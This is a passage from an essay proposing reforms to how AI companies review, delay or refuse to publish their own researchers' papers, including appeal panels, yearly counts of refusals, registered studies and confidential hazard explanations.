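Some reforms would make review fairer to authors without changing who makes the decision. For example, a company could publish its criteria, so that authors know what to expect and outsiders can compare the rules with the papers. Critics might object that detailed commercial criteria would help competitors, while vague ones could justify any refusal. A company could avoid much of this problem by also listing unacceptable reasons for refusal, such as an unflattering finding, since competitors would learn nothing useful from that list.

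Authors who know their reviewers' names can ask them questions and spot conflicts of interest. But named reviewers might approve a colleague's bad paper to avoid a quarrel, and Google said it had feared that Gebru would spread her reviewers' feedback around the company. As a compromise, a company could tell the author each reviewer's department and role, and give the names only to whoever hears an appeal.

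If reviewers gave their reasons in writing, authors could correct a reviewer's misreading. Company lawyers have a strong argument against this, because a memo saying a paper could help people suing the company might itself end up in court. The company could keep the legal advice confidential but still tell the author in writing which passage to change and the general reason. Some of these notes would be too vague to be useful, but an author could at least respond to a note that names a passage.

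Google's two-week rule set a deadline for authors. A deadline for reviewers would stop them from blocking a paper by not responding, but hurried reviewers might reject papers they hadn't read, and automatically approving papers when the deadline passed could release something dangerous. Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* suggests identifying low-risk work quickly so that reviewers can spend their time on the rest. Automatic approval could then be limited to low-risk papers, while potentially hazardous ones would go to a specialist with a separate deadline.

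### Who should decide

An appeal does little good if it goes to someone with the same interests as the first reviewer. Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light* that the head of OpenAI's economic research reported to Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. An economist there who appealed up the management chain would soon reach an executive responsible for the company's public standing. A panel outside the business line would consist of people whose pay and promotion don't depend on product sales or the company's image.

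Meta has created something similar, the Oversight Board, for posts on its platforms. According to the board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), it has 20 outside experts, makes binding decisions on individual content, and issues policy recommendations that Meta must respond to. Meta also funds the board, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*.

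Secrecy is a bigger problem than money for a panel reviewing research papers. Its members would need to see unpublished methods, and many people who could understand them work for competitors. The Partnership on AI has proposed a pool of experts who sign strict confidentiality agreements. This pool would help authors but leave the public no better informed.

A panel that can only give advice may also have little effect. The Partnership describes how a US biosecurity board recommended redacting parts of some research, then reversed its recommendation after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody found out whether the researchers would have followed the original advice.

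Companies could also handle hazard and commercial objections separately. Security or biology specialists would decide whether a paper was dangerous, and product managers could ask only for a fixed delay. The strongest objection is that the two concerns overlap, as they do in Anthropic's policy on capabilities research. The Partnership says it is hard to distinguish real worries about harm from efforts to protect intellectual property. Separating the decisions would still work when motives are mixed, because once the specialists had cleared a paper, the company could no longer cite danger and would have to release it when the commercial delay ended.

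University research contracts offer a model for such a delay. They commonly give a sponsor a fixed period, often 30 to 90 days, to ask the university to remove its confidential information or to file a patent. After that, the university may publish. Agreements with AI companies can be stricter. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships typically require the company's approval, though they give no figures.

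A company could reasonably object that it pays its employees' whole salaries and owns their work, so it deserves more control than a sponsor does. A strict time limit could also force it to release a valuable trade secret or a dangerous protocol. Any workable rule would need exceptions for both, and a company could use those exceptions to avoid the rule unless someone counted how often it claimed them.

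### Public counts and registered studies

A company could publish yearly totals of the papers its staff submitted for review and of those it approved, delayed and refused, with the general reasons. These totals would reveal Company B's 45 refusals, but they would also make B look worse than Company C, whose researchers had stopped looking for problems. Managers could keep the number of refusals low by persuading authors to withdraw papers first, so the totals would need to include withdrawals. They would probably be more useful for tracking one company from year to year than for ranking companies against each other.

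Researchers could also register a study before they know its result, recording the question, the data and the planned analysis. If the company then published nothing, outsiders could ask why. Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team knew of no published Facebook research on failed measures against hate speech, although the company had presumably tried several. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) made a related recommendation to the Partnership on AI, that publishers should require authors to publish their expected results. It also considered the worry that its recommendations as a whole could create a "black market" for AI research.

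Medicine already requires registration for many trials, but *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* notes that sponsored research may still be biased in its design, choice of subjects and analysis. Technology companies can also test many designs on their own users in private and register only the one they like. If a company then repeats that design on new data, a lucky result will probably disappear, but a design that tends to miss harm will miss it again. For example, an experiment in which people leave a social network for a few weeks may not detect damage that built up over years.

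The choice of statistical threshold can matter as much as the design. Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team describe a Meta study of well-being that accepted a benefit as significant at p < 0.1, where p is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance. In Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015 before a correction for testing many outcomes and 0.076 after it, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant, although it would have met the well-being study's threshold. Registration would make both thresholds public in advance, but it would not force a company to use the same one for benefits and harms.

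Registration also suits some kinds of AI research better than others. A planned experiment on users has a question and an end date, whereas engineers improving a training method may change direction every day. Competitors could learn a lot from a public list of a company's plans, so the register might have to keep each entry sealed for a year or two.

### Explaining a refusal without spreading the hazard

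Nearly all these reforms require a company to say more about the papers it holds back, which can itself be dangerous. The Partnership on AI warned that a discussion of possible misuse could give criminals a "roadmap". If a company announced that it had withheld a way to get dangerous DNA past suppliers' screening software, attackers would learn that such a method existed and where to look for it. Even a count can reveal something if a company with one small biology team reports that it refused a single biology paper in a quarter.

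Yearly totals under broad headings would reduce that risk. The Partnership also suggests that authors could describe the hazard to reviewers and redact the description before publication. When a company refuses outright to publish a paper, it could give an outside specialist the full explanation under a confidentiality agreement and set a date to reconsider the decision.

The public would then have to trust the specialist, who would need a right to disagree openly, much like METR's right to comment on Anthropic's redactions. The specialist could report, for example, that three of a company's eleven refusals to publish on hazard grounds were unjustified, without describing any of the papers.
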